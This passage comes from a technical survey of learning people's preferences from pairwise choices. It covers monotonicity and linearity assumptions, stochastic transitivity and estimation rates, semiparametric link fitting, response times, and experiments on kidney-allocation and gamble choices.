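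Trees need more care, since monotone curves at every leaf do not make the whole model monotone. Suppose that utility for patients without dependents is 0, 0.5 or 1 if they would gain one, two or three decades, respectively, and that it is 0.6 for any patient with a dependent. Neither curve decreases, but a patient who would gain three decades has utility 1 without a dependent and 0.6 with one, so having a dependent counts against them. An analyst who wants monotonicity has to impose it across the leaves as well as within each one.

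In the running example, monotonicity gives lower bounds on choice probabilities for a patient nobody has compared. Like B, patient D has two dependents and has waited three years, but D would gain 25 years instead of 20. By monotonicity, D has at least B's utility. So p(D,B) is at least 0.5, and p(D,C) is at least p(B,C) = 0.8.

### Linearity

*Linearity* means that each extra unit of a feature adds the same amount of utility, so that

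p(a,b) = σ(w₁(a₁ − b₁) + … + w_d(a_d − b_d))

for some weights w. With the logistic curve this is logistic regression on the differences between the two patients, and with the normal curve it is probit regression. Linearity makes a separate assumption about compositionality unnecessary, since a weighted sum is already additive. It also makes every curve monotone, in the expected direction if the weights are nonnegative. When every choice probability can occur, a person can be linear under only one of the two links, because the log-odds are not proportional to the probit scale.

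| Assumption about utility | Unknowns for the 81 patients |
|---|---|
| None, or monotonicity alone | 80 |
| Additive at each leaf, one conditioning feature | 20 |
| Additive | 8 |
| Linear | 4 |

Linearity is plausible for someone who treats the waiting list as a queue and gives equal credit for every year on it. It fails for the participants who care only whether a patient has any dependents, and when returns diminish. Another simulated decision-maker, DM3, rounds the logarithm of the years gained down to a whole number of points. If the logarithm is natural, 8 years and 20 years are both worth two points, but 21 years is worth three. A straight line would misrepresent this step function both within the steps and at their edges.

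When linearity holds, it gives sharper predictions. With a logistic link and nonnegative weights, the two known probabilities imply that p(D,B) is at least 0.68, compared with 0.5 from monotonicity. A's advantage over B cannot come only from its two extra years of waiting, because C has waited four years longer than B. A large weight on waiting would help C even more, and B could then beat C 80% of the time only if years of life also had a large weight. This argument fails for an additive model with monotone curves, because the curve for waiting could rise steeply between three and five years and be flat from five to seven, which would leave the bound at 0.5.

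The assumption that utility is linear becomes less restrictive as we add features. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, assume linear utility but point out that it only needs to be linear in the features the analyst constructs, not in the raw attributes. For example, we can replace the number of dependents with two yes-or-no features, "at least one" and "at least two". A linear model in these can represent any curve over 0, 1 and 2 dependents. If we do the same for all four features, the linear model is the additive model, with its 8 unknowns. Adding products of features allows for interactions, and with a separate yes-or-no feature for every patient, a linear model can represent any utility function over the patients.

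Wojtowicz and colleagues want linearity because it makes different people's preferences easy to combine. If everyone's utility is linear in the same features, a weighted sum of those utilities is linear too, and we get its feature weights by averaging the individual weights. The researchers prove that the effect of a decision-making system on everyone's welfare then depends on a single list of numbers, one per feature. If one participant had a threshold at one dependent and another had a threshold at two, the raw features would not be enough. The list would need an entry for each threshold, even though each person uses only one.

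### Monotonicity without additivity

An analyst can also drop additivity and keep monotonicity. Utility is then any function of all the features that never falls when a feature improves. Cousins and colleagues call these multivariate monotonic models. They would suit a person who judges each patient by their weakest point, on the grounds that a kidney is wasted if anything goes wrong. This person would not rate a patient any higher for an extra decade of life expectancy if the main concern was drinking, but would rate them much higher if the main concern was short life expectancy. No additive model can represent this. A tree with one conditioning feature can't either if all four features are involved, because each branch adds up the other three features, while this person looks at the weakest of them.

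These models fail when a feature can count for or against a patient depending on the rest of the patient's situation. A participant might favour longer working hours after the transplant for a patient who lives alone and shorter hours for a single parent. A tree that splits on dependents could model this participant's preferences, as long as the analyst let the curve for hours rise at some leaves and fall at others.

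Monotonicity alone also does not predict which patient a person will choose more often in most comparisons. Only 1,215 of the 3,240 pairs in the first kidney data set (37.5%) have one patient who is at least as good on every feature. In the other pairs, the person has to trade one feature against another. A flexible monotone model can learn that a participant uses a threshold, but Cousins and colleagues object that it would not explain the threshold's role in the decision. Without a separate curve for dependents, an analyst cannot see the step.

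## Learning when only the axioms are assumed

Assumptions about features reduce the number of unknowns, and assuming a functional form reduces it further. An analyst who wants to assume neither has to infer more from the same answers. How difficult this is depends on which axiom the analyst still assumes. Learning under strong stochastic transitivity takes little extra data but a lot of computation, while under moderate transitivity, comparing more options doesn't help.

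### One answer per pair

Shah and colleagues consider n options and a single comparison of each pair. The unknowns are the choice probabilities, arranged in an n-by-n table. The data are a table of the same shape, with a 1 where the row option won and a 0 where it lost. The analyst estimates every probability, written p̂(i,j), and the error is the average squared difference from the truth:

error = (1/n²) Σ (p̂(i,j) − p(i,j))²

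An error of 0.01 means that the estimates are typically off by ten percentage points. The question is how small an analyst can make this error for the worst table that an axiom allows.

Under strong transitivity, the smallest achievable worst-case error lies between c/n and C(log n)²/n, where c and C are constants that do not depend on n. For a utility-difference model with a known link, such as the logistic or normal curve, it is proportional to 1/n. Assuming only strong transitivity therefore increases this error by at most a factor of (log n)², up to constants that the theorems do not specify. When the data cover only some of the pairs, the average number of comparisons per option replaces n in these rates.

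No method can beat 1/n, even when the ranking is known. Suppose each option always beats everything two or more places below it. Each of the n − 1 neighbouring pairs can still have any probability between 0.5 and 1, whatever the others are. One answer per pair is too little to estimate these probabilities well, so about n of the n² entries keep an error of fixed size.

The more surprising part is that one answer per pair is enough to learn anything. It works because neighbouring entries of the table can share their data. Suppose again that we know the ranking from best to worst, so that entries never fall along a row or rise down a column. Cut the table into blocks of m rows and m columns, and estimate every entry in a block by the proportion of 1s in it. There are two sources of error:

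- *Chance.* An average of m² answers has a variance of at most 1/(4m²).
- *Differences within a block.* Take a line of blocks that touch corner to corner, running up and to the right. The lowest probability in each block is at least the highest in the one before, so their ranges add up to at most 1. There are fewer than 2n/m such lines and (n/m)² blocks, so the average range is at most 2m/n. The variance of the entries in a block is at most a quarter of its range, which averages at most m/(2n).

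The total is smallest, at 0.75/n^(2/3), when m is the cube root of n. With 1,000 options, the blocks are 10 by 10 and the estimates are typically off by no more than nine percentage points, even though nobody has answered any question twice. Least squares, which finds the monotone table closest to the data, in effect adapts the blocks to the data and reduces the error to roughly 1/n.

Not knowing the ranking adds little error. There are n! possible rankings, and the logarithm of n! is about n log n. Dividing this by the n² entries gives an added error of about (log n)/n.

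### Why moderate transitivity does not help

Shah and colleagues prove that under moderate or weak transitivity, the worst-case error stays above a fixed constant however large n is. A slightly altered version of their example shows why. The options are numbered from best to worst. When an odd-numbered option is compared with an even-numbered one below it, the better option's probability of winning can be anything from 0.6 to 1. In every other pair, it is exactly 0.6.

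Moderate transitivity requires p(i,k) to be at least the smaller of p(i,j) and p(j,k). If j is odd, p(i,j) is 0.6, and if j is even, p(j,k) is 0.6. The smaller one is therefore always 0.6, and the condition never restricts the free pairs any further. (The published proof uses 0.5 instead of 0.6, but the ties then break the axiom. Option 2 would tie with 3, and 3 with 1, so 2 could not lose to 1 more often than not.)

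About a quarter of all pairs are free, and an answer about one free pair gives no information about another. If each free probability is equally likely to be 0.6 or 1, the best guess after one answer about a pair is still typically off by 17 percentage points. Adding options only adds more free pairs. Under strong transitivity, by contrast, if p(i,k) is high, every entry above it and to its right must be at least as high.

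The experiments with rectangles, lotteries and frog calls violated strong transitivity but not moderate transitivity. Moderate transitivity fits those data better, but it doesn't let an analyst use answers about one pair to learn about another. The analyst can still ask about each pair many times. A hundred answers per pair give a standard error of at most 0.05 under any axiom, but for a hundred options that takes 495,000 answers. The alternative is to bring back features, so that comparing two patients also gives information about similar patients.

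### The best estimate and the one we can compute

The least-squares estimate that achieves the 1/n rate requires a search over all n! rankings. Shah and colleagues suspect that no algorithm can find it in *polynomial time*, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of n, so they study a simpler method, *singular value thresholding*. Any table is a sum of simple patterns, each a single column of numbers multiplied by a single row. A few large patterns make up most of a strongly transitive table, while noise is spread thinly over many small ones, so the method shrinks all the patterns and drops the small ones. Keeping s patterns loses at most 1/s of the average squared signal and lets in noise of about s/n. The best choice, s = √n, gives an error proportional to 1/√n. No other threshold improves on this rate for every table.

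*Feeling the Bern* (Shah, Balakrishnan and Wainwright, 2016) proposes a method that also returns a strongly transitive table. It first ranks the options by their number of wins. It then finds the largest set of options whose win counts differ by no more than √n log n and shuffles them at random. Finally, it fits the closest monotone table for the resulting ranking. Without the shuffle, equally good options would be ranked by luck, and the last step would fit their lucky wins as real differences.

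The same paper contains the main evidence that fast methods must sacrifice accuracy. Tables with a large group of interchangeable options are easier to estimate, and a slow method can exploit this without being given the group's size. The researchers prove that any fast method must do worse by a factor of about √n on some such tables if the *planted clique* problem is hard. That problem is to find a small hidden group of mutually connected nodes in a large random network, and most computer scientists believe no fast algorithm solves it. According to *Towards Optimal Estimation of Bivariate Isotonic Matrices with Unknown Permutations* (2018), results like this led several researchers to conjecture a similar gap for the ordinary worst-case error.

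Later work has narrowed that gap but not closed it. *Breaking the 1/√n Barrier* (2018) gave the first fast algorithm to beat 1/√n for all strongly transitive tables, with a squared error of about 1/n^(3/4). Ignoring constants and logarithms, the typical error for 10,000 options is ten percentage points at the 1/√n rate, three at the newer rate and one at the best possible rate.

Researchers have closed the gap for a related problem, in which experts answer questions and a better expert is at least as likely as a worse one to get each question right, but the questions need not have any order of difficulty. *Optimal rates for ranking a permuted isotonic matrix in polynomial time* (2023) gives a fast algorithm that ranks the experts as accurately as any method can. It repeatedly sets aside questions on which the experts still to be ranked must perform almost equally, and compares those experts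 on the remaining questions. But with n experts and n questions, the best possible ranking error in this more general problem is about 1/n^(5/6), which is larger than 1/n. A fast algorithm can therefore be optimal here with a larger error, so the result does not settle the original question. Carpentier and Verzelen (2025), in *Statistical and computational challenges in ranking*, report that the gap under strong transitivity has been only partly closed and that researchers still conjecture it to be real.

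### A transitive table that no utility difference fits

Strong transitivity is useful partly because some tables satisfy it without being close to a utility-difference model. Shah and colleagues construct one from choices between four cars. The cars travel 20, 18, 12 and 6 kilometres per litre, and the more economical ones are also more comfortable. A buyer always picks the more economical car if the two differ by at least 10 kilometres per litre, and otherwise chooses by comfort, with some noise.

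| Probability of choosing | against car 2 | against car 3 | against car 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car 1 | 0.750 | 0.875 | 1 |
| Car 2 | | 0.875 | 1 |
| Car 3 | | | 0.625 |

These probabilities violate Debreu's quadruple condition. Since p(1,2) is larger than p(3,4), a utility-difference model would need p(1,3) to be at least p(2,4), but p(1,3) is 0.875 and p(2,4) is 1.

To measure the misfit, we can replace each car with n/4 identical ones. Whatever its utilities and link, a utility-difference model has to close a gap of 1/8 between two of the probabilities, so at best it misses each by 1/16. Over the whole table, the typical error is at least 1/32, or about three percentage points, and more data cannot reduce it. This limit is modest, since a model whose link has nearly flat stretches can come as close to 1/32 as we like. The example shows that the axiom permits such choices, but not how often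 people make them.

Fixing the link in advance can do more damage. In one simulation, the better of any two options wins 90% of the time, however far apart they are. The probit model's error levels off as n grows, while the error from singular value thresholding keeps falling. Yet a utility-difference model fits these data perfectly if its link jumps to 0.9 for any positive difference. The probit model's only mistake is using the normal curve as its link, which suggests keeping the utility difference and letting the data determine the link.

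### Fitting the link and the utility together

Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, does this for pairwise choices in general, though his application is the training of language models. One of his methods adapts an idea that the econometrician Stephen Cosslett published in 1983:

1. Take a candidate utility and compute the utility difference for every comparison.
2. Sort the comparisons by that difference.
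3. Among all curves that never fall, find the one that makes the observed choices most likely.
4. Record that likelihood as the candidate's score, and keep the candidate with the highest score.

The third step is called *isotonic regression*. Although there are infinitely many possible curves, a simple procedure finds the best one. It starts with the comparisons in sorted order, marking each one 1 if the first option won and 0 if it lost. Wherever a value is higher than the next, the procedure replaces both with their average. It repeats this, averaging whole groups where necessary, until no value is higher than the next.

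Suppose a person makes five choices, each between two kidney patients, and each candidate utility is the years gained plus w times the number of dependents. The table gives the first patient's advantage over the second on each feature.

| Comparison | Years | Dependents | First patient chosen? | Difference, w = 0 | Difference, w = 10 | Difference, w = 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −10 | −1 | no | −10 | −20 | −24 |
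| 2 | −15 | +1 | yes | −15 | −5 | −1 |
| 3 | +12 | −1 | no | 12 | 2 | −2 |
| 4 | −4 | +1 | yes | −4 | 6 | 10 |
| 5 | +5 | +1 | yes | 5 | 15 | 19 |

With w = 10, the comparisons are already in order and the outcomes are 0, 1, 0, 1, 1. The second value is higher than the third, so we replace both with 1/2. The fitted probabilities are then 0, 1/2, 1/2, 1 and 1, and the likelihood of the five choices is 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.25.

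With w = 0, the order is 2, 1, 4, 5, 3 and the outcomes are 1, 0, 1, 1, 0. The first two values average to 1/2, and so do the last two. But the value before the last two is 1, which is greater than 1/2, so we average all three to get 2/3. The likelihood is 1/2 × 1/2 × 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/3 = 0.037. The model fits the person's choices much better if dependents matter.

With w = 14, both losses come before all three wins, so a curve that jumps from 0 to 1 fits perfectly and the score is 1. Every w above 13.5 also scores 1, so five comparisons are too few to distinguish these weights. The fitted link is also implausible, because it makes every choice certain. An unrestricted curve can overfit small data sets, and only more data can correct this.

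### What stays identified

The score depends only on the order of the utility differences, so transforming the differences without changing their order leaves the score unchanged. But the transformed numbers must still add up like utility differences. If the data contain enough triples of options, with differences of every size, only multiplication by a positive constant allows this, as under the three axioms for utility differences. Kallus proves a version of this result, so utility is again identified up to its unit and zero point.

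He also proves that the method is *consistent*, meaning that its estimate approaches the true utility, up to unit and zero point, as the number of comparisons N grows. The theorem assumes that the true utility is among the candidates, that the set of candidates is not too complex, and that utility differences vary continuously. The last assumption fails for the first kidney data set, because its 81 possible patients have only finitely many utility differences. Even unlimited data on those patients would not fully determine their utilities.

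The theorem doesn't give a rate at which the estimate improves. Kallus gives rates for two other methods. The first replaces the monotone curve with a smooth estimate of how often the first option wins at each utility difference. This method is designed so that small errors in the curve have only a second-order effect on the utility. It can't distinguish a utility from its negative, so the analyst has to check afterwards that the options with higher estimated utility are the ones people choose. The second method pairs every win for the first option with every loss and counts how often the win has the larger utility difference, without estimating the curve. In the kidney example, this happens in 2 of the 6 pairs when w = 0, 5 when w = 10 and all 6 when w = 14.

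For simple utilities, such as a weighted sum of a few features, both methods have an error proportional to about 1/√N, the usual rate when the link is known. The guarantees are weaker for more flexible utilities. In one of Kallus's examples, the guaranteed error shrinks as 1/N^(1/4) for the smooth method and 1/N^(1/12) for the ranking method, so halving it takes 16 times and 4,096 times as much data, respectively.

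His simulations use 1,000 comparisons and a family of links that starts at the logistic curve and gradually flattens around zero. At the far end of the family, people barely respond to small utility differences but almost always respond to large ones, much as with a just noticeable difference. All the methods do well when the link is logistic. As the flat stretch grows, a standard method that assumes the logistic curve gets worse, while the smooth method does best throughout. The method with the monotone curve is nearly unaffected by the link but does less well overall, because its score changes abruptly as the utility changes. The ranking method also gets worse as the flat stretch grows, because the version simple enough to run approximates its count with a logistic curve.

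An analyst can assume even less by letting the link differ from pair to pair. In 1975 the econometrician Charles Manski proposed assuming only that the option with higher utility wins more than half the time, which amounts to weak stochastic transitivity stated in terms of a utility. The analyst then picks the utility that agrees with the most choices. Kallus notes that when utility is a weighted sum of features, this recovers the weights, up to scale, at a rate of 1/N^(1/3), so halving the error takes eight times the data instead of four. Weak transitivity is therefore useful if we also assume that utility is linear. With flexible utilities, the choices usually don't narrow down the utility enough, because very different utilities can agree on which option is better in every pair.

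### Flexible utility with a fixed link

Gaussian-process models, the subject of Benavoli's tutorial, do the opposite. They fix the link, often as the normal curve, and let utility be almost any function of the features. A *Gaussian process* is a probability distribution over functions, under which the utilities of any list of options have a joint normal distribution. The analyst chooses the correlations so that similar options have similar utilities, then updates the distribution as choices come in.

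Suppose that, before we see any data, every utility has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the utilities of a patient who would gain 20 years and one who would gain 21 have a correlation of 0.95. If we learned that the first patient's utility was 1, we would expect the second's to be 0.95, with a standard deviation of 0.31. For a patient whose utility has a correlation of only 0.2 with the first's, we would expect 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.98, so we would have learned almost nothing about that patient's utility.

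Correlating the utilities of different options means the model doesn't have to treat each one separately. The model also shows where its estimates are still uncertain, which helps in choosing the next question. But the correlations are an assumption about the domain. For example, a model that assumes utility changes smoothly needs many choices to find a sharp threshold at one dependent.

### Which preferences can finite data recover?

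Even without noise, more choices may not bring an analyst closer to the truth. Suppose a person always prefers patients who would gain more years, and we have seen them compare patients at every whole number of years from 0 to 30. A utility that is correct at the whole numbers but swings wildly between them fits all of these choices. Testing every half-year or every week doesn't rule this out, because the swings can be narrower still. An infinite list of comparisons could identify a continuous preference exactly, but however many of them we use, a preference that fits a finite number could be badly wrong.

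*Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (Christopher Chambers, Federico Echenique and Nicolas Lambert, 2021) gives conditions under which every preference that fits the data converges to the true one. The main condition is that the preferences under consideration have no regions of indifference, so that near any two tied options there are two that do not tie. The limits of these preferences must also satisfy this condition, which excludes ever-narrower swings. A typical way to ensure this is to assume monotonicity. If more years are always better, the utility of 20.5 years lies between the utilities of 20 and 21. The result extends to people who make mistakes, as long as they choose the better option more than half the time. The estimate is then the preference that contradicts the fewest choices, which is Manski's idea without a weighted sum.

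Convergence may still be very slow. Machine-learning theorists have a stricter requirement, *learnability*, which is that some fixed number of choices is enough to reach a given accuracy, whatever the person's preference and whichever questions come up. Whether a theory is learnable depends on its *VC dimension*, the size of the largest set of questions for which the theory allows every possible pattern of answers. If the VC dimension is infinite, the theory is not learnable in this sense.

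Pathikrit Basu and Echenique calculated this dimension for theories of choice under uncertainty in *On the Falsifiability and Learnability of Decision Theories* (2020). The options are bets whose payoffs depend on which of several states of the world occurs. For expected utility, in which a person weights each payoff by the probability of its state, the dimension grows in proportion to the number of states. In Choquet expected utility, a person gives a weight to every set of states, and these weights need not add up like probabilities. Its dimension grows exponentially with the number of states. In max-min expected utility, a person considers many probability distributions and judges each bet by the one that gives it the lowest expected utility. Its dimension is infinite with three or more states, so it is not learnable.

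The same calculation gives an infinite dimension if we assume only monotonicity and the features are continuous, but a dimension of four if we assume a weighted sum of four features. With continuous features, we can choose any number of patients such that each is better than every other in some respect. Monotonicity doesn't restrict how a person ranks these patients, so every pattern of answers is possible if each patient appears in only one question. An analyst who assumes only monotonicity will therefore get the preference right eventually, but cannot say beforehand how many choices will be enough.

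### What response times add

All these methods treat the option a person chooses more often as the better one. This can be wrong if an option's utility is its average appeal and the noise is lopsided. Suppose A seems better than B by 1 unit on 70% of occasions and worse by 4 units on the other 30%. The person usually picks A, but A's average appeal is half a unit lower than B's.

In *Time Will Tell* (2021), Carlos Alós-Ferrer, Ernst Fehr and Nick Netzer show that response times can reveal which of two options a person prefers, without any assumption about the shape of the noise. They assume only that the noise averages zero and that people answer faster when they perceive a larger difference. If, at every time t, the person is at least as likely to have already chosen A as to have chosen B, then A has at least as much utility as B.

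To prove this, let V be the perceived advantage of A on a given occasion. Choosing A by time t means that V is above some threshold s, and choosing B by then means that V is below −s. The condition is therefore that P(V > s) is at least P(V < −s) for every s. The average of V is the integral of the difference between these two probabilities over all positive s, so it cannot be negative. In the lopsided example, the choices of B all come first, because 4 units is a larger difference than 1, so the condition fails and the analyst knows not to trust the 70%.

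Stronger assumptions about the noise give stronger results. If the noise is symmetric, V is above its average on half of all occasions. The time by which the person has chosen the better option on half of all occasions therefore measures the utility difference, and it is shorter when the difference is larger. If the noise also has the same distribution for every pair, as in a utility-difference model, we can use response times to predict choice probabilities for pairs the person has never faced.

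This gives the missing probability in the running example without a formula for the link. Let T be the time by which the person has chosen B over C on half of all occasions, so that T corresponds to a perceived difference of u(B) − u(C). For the person to choose B over A within time T, the noise must overcome A's advantage over B, which is u(A) − u(B), and add at least a further u(B) − u(C). These sum to u(A) − u(C), which is also the noise needed for the person to choose C over A. So p(C,A) is the probability of choosing B over A within time T. If the person chooses B over A on 30% of occasions, and a third of those choices come before T, then p(C,A) is 0.1 and p(A,C) is 0.9.

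The prediction depends on time and perceived difference being related in the same way for every pair. Longer patient descriptions take longer to read, and people speed up with practice, so an analyst would have to correct for both. The prediction also requires all comparisons to be equally noisy, so it fails for similar options in the same way as any other utility-difference model.

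## Tests on human choices

A model derived from axioms could improve on a standard one by predicting choices better, or by predicting them equally well while describing more accurately how people make them. Cousins and colleagues compared their models with standard ones on kidney allocation. Researchers who study choices between gambles have instead written theories as constraints on a neural network and measured how much accuracy improves as they relax each constraint.

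### The kidney experiment

Cousins and colleagues used the answers that Boerstler and colleagues had collected over two weeks. Patients in Study One differed in child dependents, decades of life gained, alcoholic drinks per day before diagnosis and past serious crimes. Patients in Study Two differed in elderly dependents, years of life gained, years waiting, weekly working hours after the transplant and weight. Cousins and colleagues removed the repeated questions and any session in which a participant failed an attention check. This left 15 participants with about 383 answers each in Study One, and 40 with about 330 each in Study Two.

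They fitted a separate model to each person. Utility was a sum of monotone curves, one per feature, and the curves could vary with one conditioning feature. They trained each model on 70% of the person's answers, tested it on the other 30%, and repeated this for 20 random splits. To choose the conditioning feature, they set aside a fifth of the training data and kept the feature that gave the fewest errors on it. They also generated 1,000 choices from each of five simulated decision-makers, which followed rules of thumb that people had described in interviews. The table gives the average proportion of test answers that each model predicted correctly, with standard deviations in brackets.

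| Model | Study One | Study Two | Simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axiom-based, logistic link | 0.90 (0.06) | 0.90 (0.05) | 0.89 (0.10) |
| Logistic regression | 0.90 (0.06) | 0.89 (0.05) | 0.85 (0.07) |
| Standard additive model | 0.87 (0.09) | 0.84 (0.11) | 0.88 (0.08) |
| Small neural network | 0.89 (0.05) | 0.86 (0.06) | 0.87 (0.08) |
| Decision tree | 0.83 (0.06) | 0.79 (0.06) | 0.82 (0.11) |
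| "Bradley-Terry" | 0.90 (0.06) | 0.78 (0.06) | 0.77 (0.06) |

With real people, the axiom-based model is as accurate as logistic regression in one study and one point more accurate in the other, a difference well within the spread. Cousins and colleagues also describe the two models' accuracy as comparable for every participant. Comparing person by person is a sharper test because some people are harder to predict than others, whatever the model.

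The axiom-based model's lead over logistic regression is larger on the simulated decision-makers, at four points, but it leads a standard additive model by only one point. The researchers also built these decision-makers from thresholds and diminishing returns, which monotone curves can represent but straight lines can't. The axiom-based model beat both logistic regression and the neural network on every simulated decision-maker except DM5, who tallies and so can choose in cycles, which the axioms exclude.

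Three of the models compared are Bradley-Terry models, although only one row of the table has that label. The model in that row uses a two-layer neural network as its utility, and it probably had too few answers to learn from in Study Two. Logistic regression on feature differences has a linear utility, and the axiom-based model in the table uses monotone curves. (Cousins and colleagues also trained a second version of the axiom-based model to predict the choice rather than its probability, and it did about equally well.) Comparing the three models therefore tests how they treat features, and gives no evidence on whether people's choices obey a transitivity law or which link they follow. The theorem also doesn't strictly apply to these patients, because features with three levels cannot satisfy codomain span.

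### What the fitted curves showed

The case for the method therefore rests on its curves. For participant P4 in Study One, they showed the interaction between decades gained and dependents. They also showed that dependents and drinks mattered most and past crimes hardly at all. The first dependent counted for much more than the second, and for some numbers of dependents the curves for decades and drinks were close to thresholds. Logistic regression also showed that dependents and drinks mattered most and that crimes did not matter, but it missed the thresholds and the interaction. A decision tree showed the interaction and the step at one dependent, but its accuracy in predicting P4's answers was 0.70, compared with 0.76 for logistic regression and 0.78 for the axiom-based model.

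DM1 is simulated, so we can check the fitted curves against its true rule. The curves rise at the first dependent and after six years of waiting, where DM1 awards points. Accuracy was 0.76, compared with 0.74 for logistic regression. Noise in DM1's choices limits how high accuracy can be. Even someone who knew the rule would mispredict 16% of choices between patients one point apart, and half of all ties.

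Nobody knows P4's true rule. Each of P4's test sets had about 115 answers, so sampling error alone is about four percentage points, twice the model's lead over logistic regression. This lead is therefore weak evidence for the curves, though they may well be right. Cousins and colleagues did not test whether users understand or trust the curves, and they say such studies are still needed.

One way to check the curves would be to ask people for their reasons. Fuławka, Hertwig and Wulff (2026), in *Large language models accurately identify decision reasons in verbal reports*, did this for gambles, using language models to classify what people wrote. In 95% of cases, the reasons implied the choice the person made, though people can also find reasons for a choice they have already made. The reasons varied more between problems than between people. If the same is true of kidney decisions, one set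 of curves per person will miss much of this variation, even with a conditioning feature.

### How much better could a model do?

People sometimes answer the same question differently, which limits every model's accuracy. On the three uncontroversial questions repeated in Study Two, participants gave their own more frequent answer at least 99% of the time, compared with 86% to 88% on the three controversial ones. The average over all six was 93%. If people are about as consistent on other pairs of patients, a model that always predicted each person's usual answer would be right about 93% of the time, only four points more often than logistic regression. Good models can therefore differ only slightly in accuracy on these data.

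Boerstler and colleagues also found that models trained on the same participant's answers from different sessions made significantly different predictions. The participant may have changed rules during the two weeks, in which case a single model of all the answers describes a mixture of rules.

In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) asked people to compare the long-run results of allocation policies, such as deaths on the waiting list, instead of individual patients. They fitted linear utilities from about 40 questions per person. Here too, linear utilities predicted choices at least as accurately as language models given the same answers and people's written explanations. However, their algorithm chose questions to narrow down the linear weights, which may have favoured the linear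 model.

### What each constraint costs

Much larger data sets exist for gambles. *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (Bourgin and colleagues, 2019) introduced one with over 240,000 judgements on more than 13,000 problems. In a typical problem of this kind, which *SimBench* (2025) reproduces, machine A pays $26 with probability 95% and loses $1 otherwise, while machine B pays $21 with probability 95% and $23 otherwise.

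Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, analysed 9,831 problems, over 30 times as many as any earlier data set. They wrote each theory as a constraint on a neural network, trained the network on about 9,000 problems, and tested it on the rest. They then relaxed the constraints one at a time:

1. *Expected utility*. A gamble's value is the sum of its payoffs' utilities, each multiplied by its probability. The network learns the utility curve. It predicted the majority's choice in 81.41% of problems.
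2. *Prospect theory*. The network also learns a curve that distorts the probabilities, which raised accuracy to 82.33%.
3. *Any value for each gamble*. The value can be any function of a gamble's own payoffs and probabilities. Prediction error fell by more than it had between the first two steps.
4. *No constraint*. The choice probability can be any function of both gambles. This brought the largest improvement of all, and accuracy reached 84.81%.

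In the third class, the probability of choosing a gamble is proportional to e raised to its value, so this is a Bradley-Terry model with no restriction on utility. The constraint that reduced accuracy the most was therefore the one closest to the axioms, that each option has its own utility and a logistic curve converts utilities into choice probabilities. Peterson and colleagues then tested which kind of context mattered. Letting the utility of a payoff depend on the other payoffs in the same gamble improved accuracy only a little, but letting it depend on the payoffs in both gambles improved it markedly.

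They used these results to design a simpler model, a *mixture of theories*, which blends two utility curves and two probability curves in proportions that depend on the problem. It predicted the majority's choice 84.15% of the time and needed less data than the unconstrained network. If one gamble is better than the other in every outcome, the model does not use utilities and gives the worse one a fixed probability of being chosen. That rule is incompatible with the transitivity law, even though the choices it describes are neither cyclic nor foolish. If a beats b in this way and b beats c, then a also beats c, so p(a,b), p(b,c) and p(a,c) are all equal, but the three axioms require p(a,c) to be higher than the other two.

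Constraints help more when there is less data. With data sets of the size earlier researchers had, theories devised by people predicted better than the flexible networks, and the networks did better only with more data. A few hundred answers about kidneys is a small data set by this standard. Cousins and colleagues likewise found that their model became accurate faster than its rivals as the training data grew from 10 answers to 100.

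### Context, averaging or guessing?

Peterson and colleagues mainly fitted the proportion of people who chose each gamble. These proportions can violate Bradley-Terry even if every person obeys it, so the failure of the third class does not show that individuals lack stable utilities. They also adjusted the mixture model to individuals, and its mean squared error was 0.058, compared with 0.063 for the best standard form of prospect theory. Context seems to matter for individuals too, but this comparison doesn't isolate its effect.

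Careless answers are another possible cause. *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* (Thomas, Straub and colleagues, 2024) compared the data, which came from online workers, with choices from laboratory studies. A network trained on laboratory choices had a mean squared error of 0.005 on new laboratory problems but 0.028 on the online ones. Networks trained on the online choices also did worse on the laboratory ones. The two groups differed most when one gamble was clearly better. The proportion choosing the better gamble was usually between 84% and 100% in the laboratory, but between 62% and 97% online.

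Thomas and colleagues could remove more than half of the gap by assuming that 27.6% of the online workers guessed and that the rest chose like laboratory participants with extra noise. Under that assumption, every choice probability lies between about 14% and 86%. A logistic link would then be wrong even if every attentive worker had a fixed value for each gamble. So part of the gain from dropping the third constraint could come from replacing the link rather than from context.

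Later work has extended this approach without settling the question. *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (2026) reports a computer search over formulas on the same data that recovered expected utility and prospect theory. Its version of prospect theory matched the neural one at 82.4%. The best formula it found counts only the advantages each gamble has over the other, which is again a form of context. *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (2025) describes language models trained to reason about these choices. The models gave explanations involving dozens of mechanisms, from framing to variety seeking, and these explanations are hard to turn into a theory.

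In *How Many Mechanisms?*, Seror (2026) instead asked how few simple rules could organise each person's choices. For most people in three data sets, a small number of rules accounted for more of the choices than standard utility models would lead us to expect. Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025) extended the approach beyond gambles in *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*. They collected over 90,000 decisions in two-player games and found that a neural network predicted them better than the leading theories.

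### Keeping a stable utility but changing the choice rule

Context effects are compatible with a stable utility. In a model that Howes and colleagues proposed in 2016, a person has a noisy estimate of each option's utility and a noisy impression of which option is higher on each feature. They combine the two kinds of evidence and choose the option with the highest expected utility. Adding a decoy that is worse than option B on every feature can make B more popular without changing B's utility, because beating the decoy is evidence that B is good.

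Fitting this model to data is slow because it requires averaging over everything the person might have perceived. De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model*, trained neural networks on simulated choices to approximate the model quickly. They also built an extended version in which the weight on each feature can shift with the average features of the menu, an idea borrowed from the *linear context logit*, a variant of Bradley-Terry. The table gives each model's total error on choices not used to fit it (negative log-likelihood, lower is better).

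| Choices between | Bradley-Terry | Linear context logit | Surrogate | Extended surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three hotels | 573 | 553 | 536 | 536 |
| Two voting districts | 3,432 | 3,305 | 3,371 | 3,276 |
| Six cars | 7,414 | 7,290 | 7,322 | 7,345 |
| Three properties | 103,669 | 100,683 | 100,450 | 99,147 |

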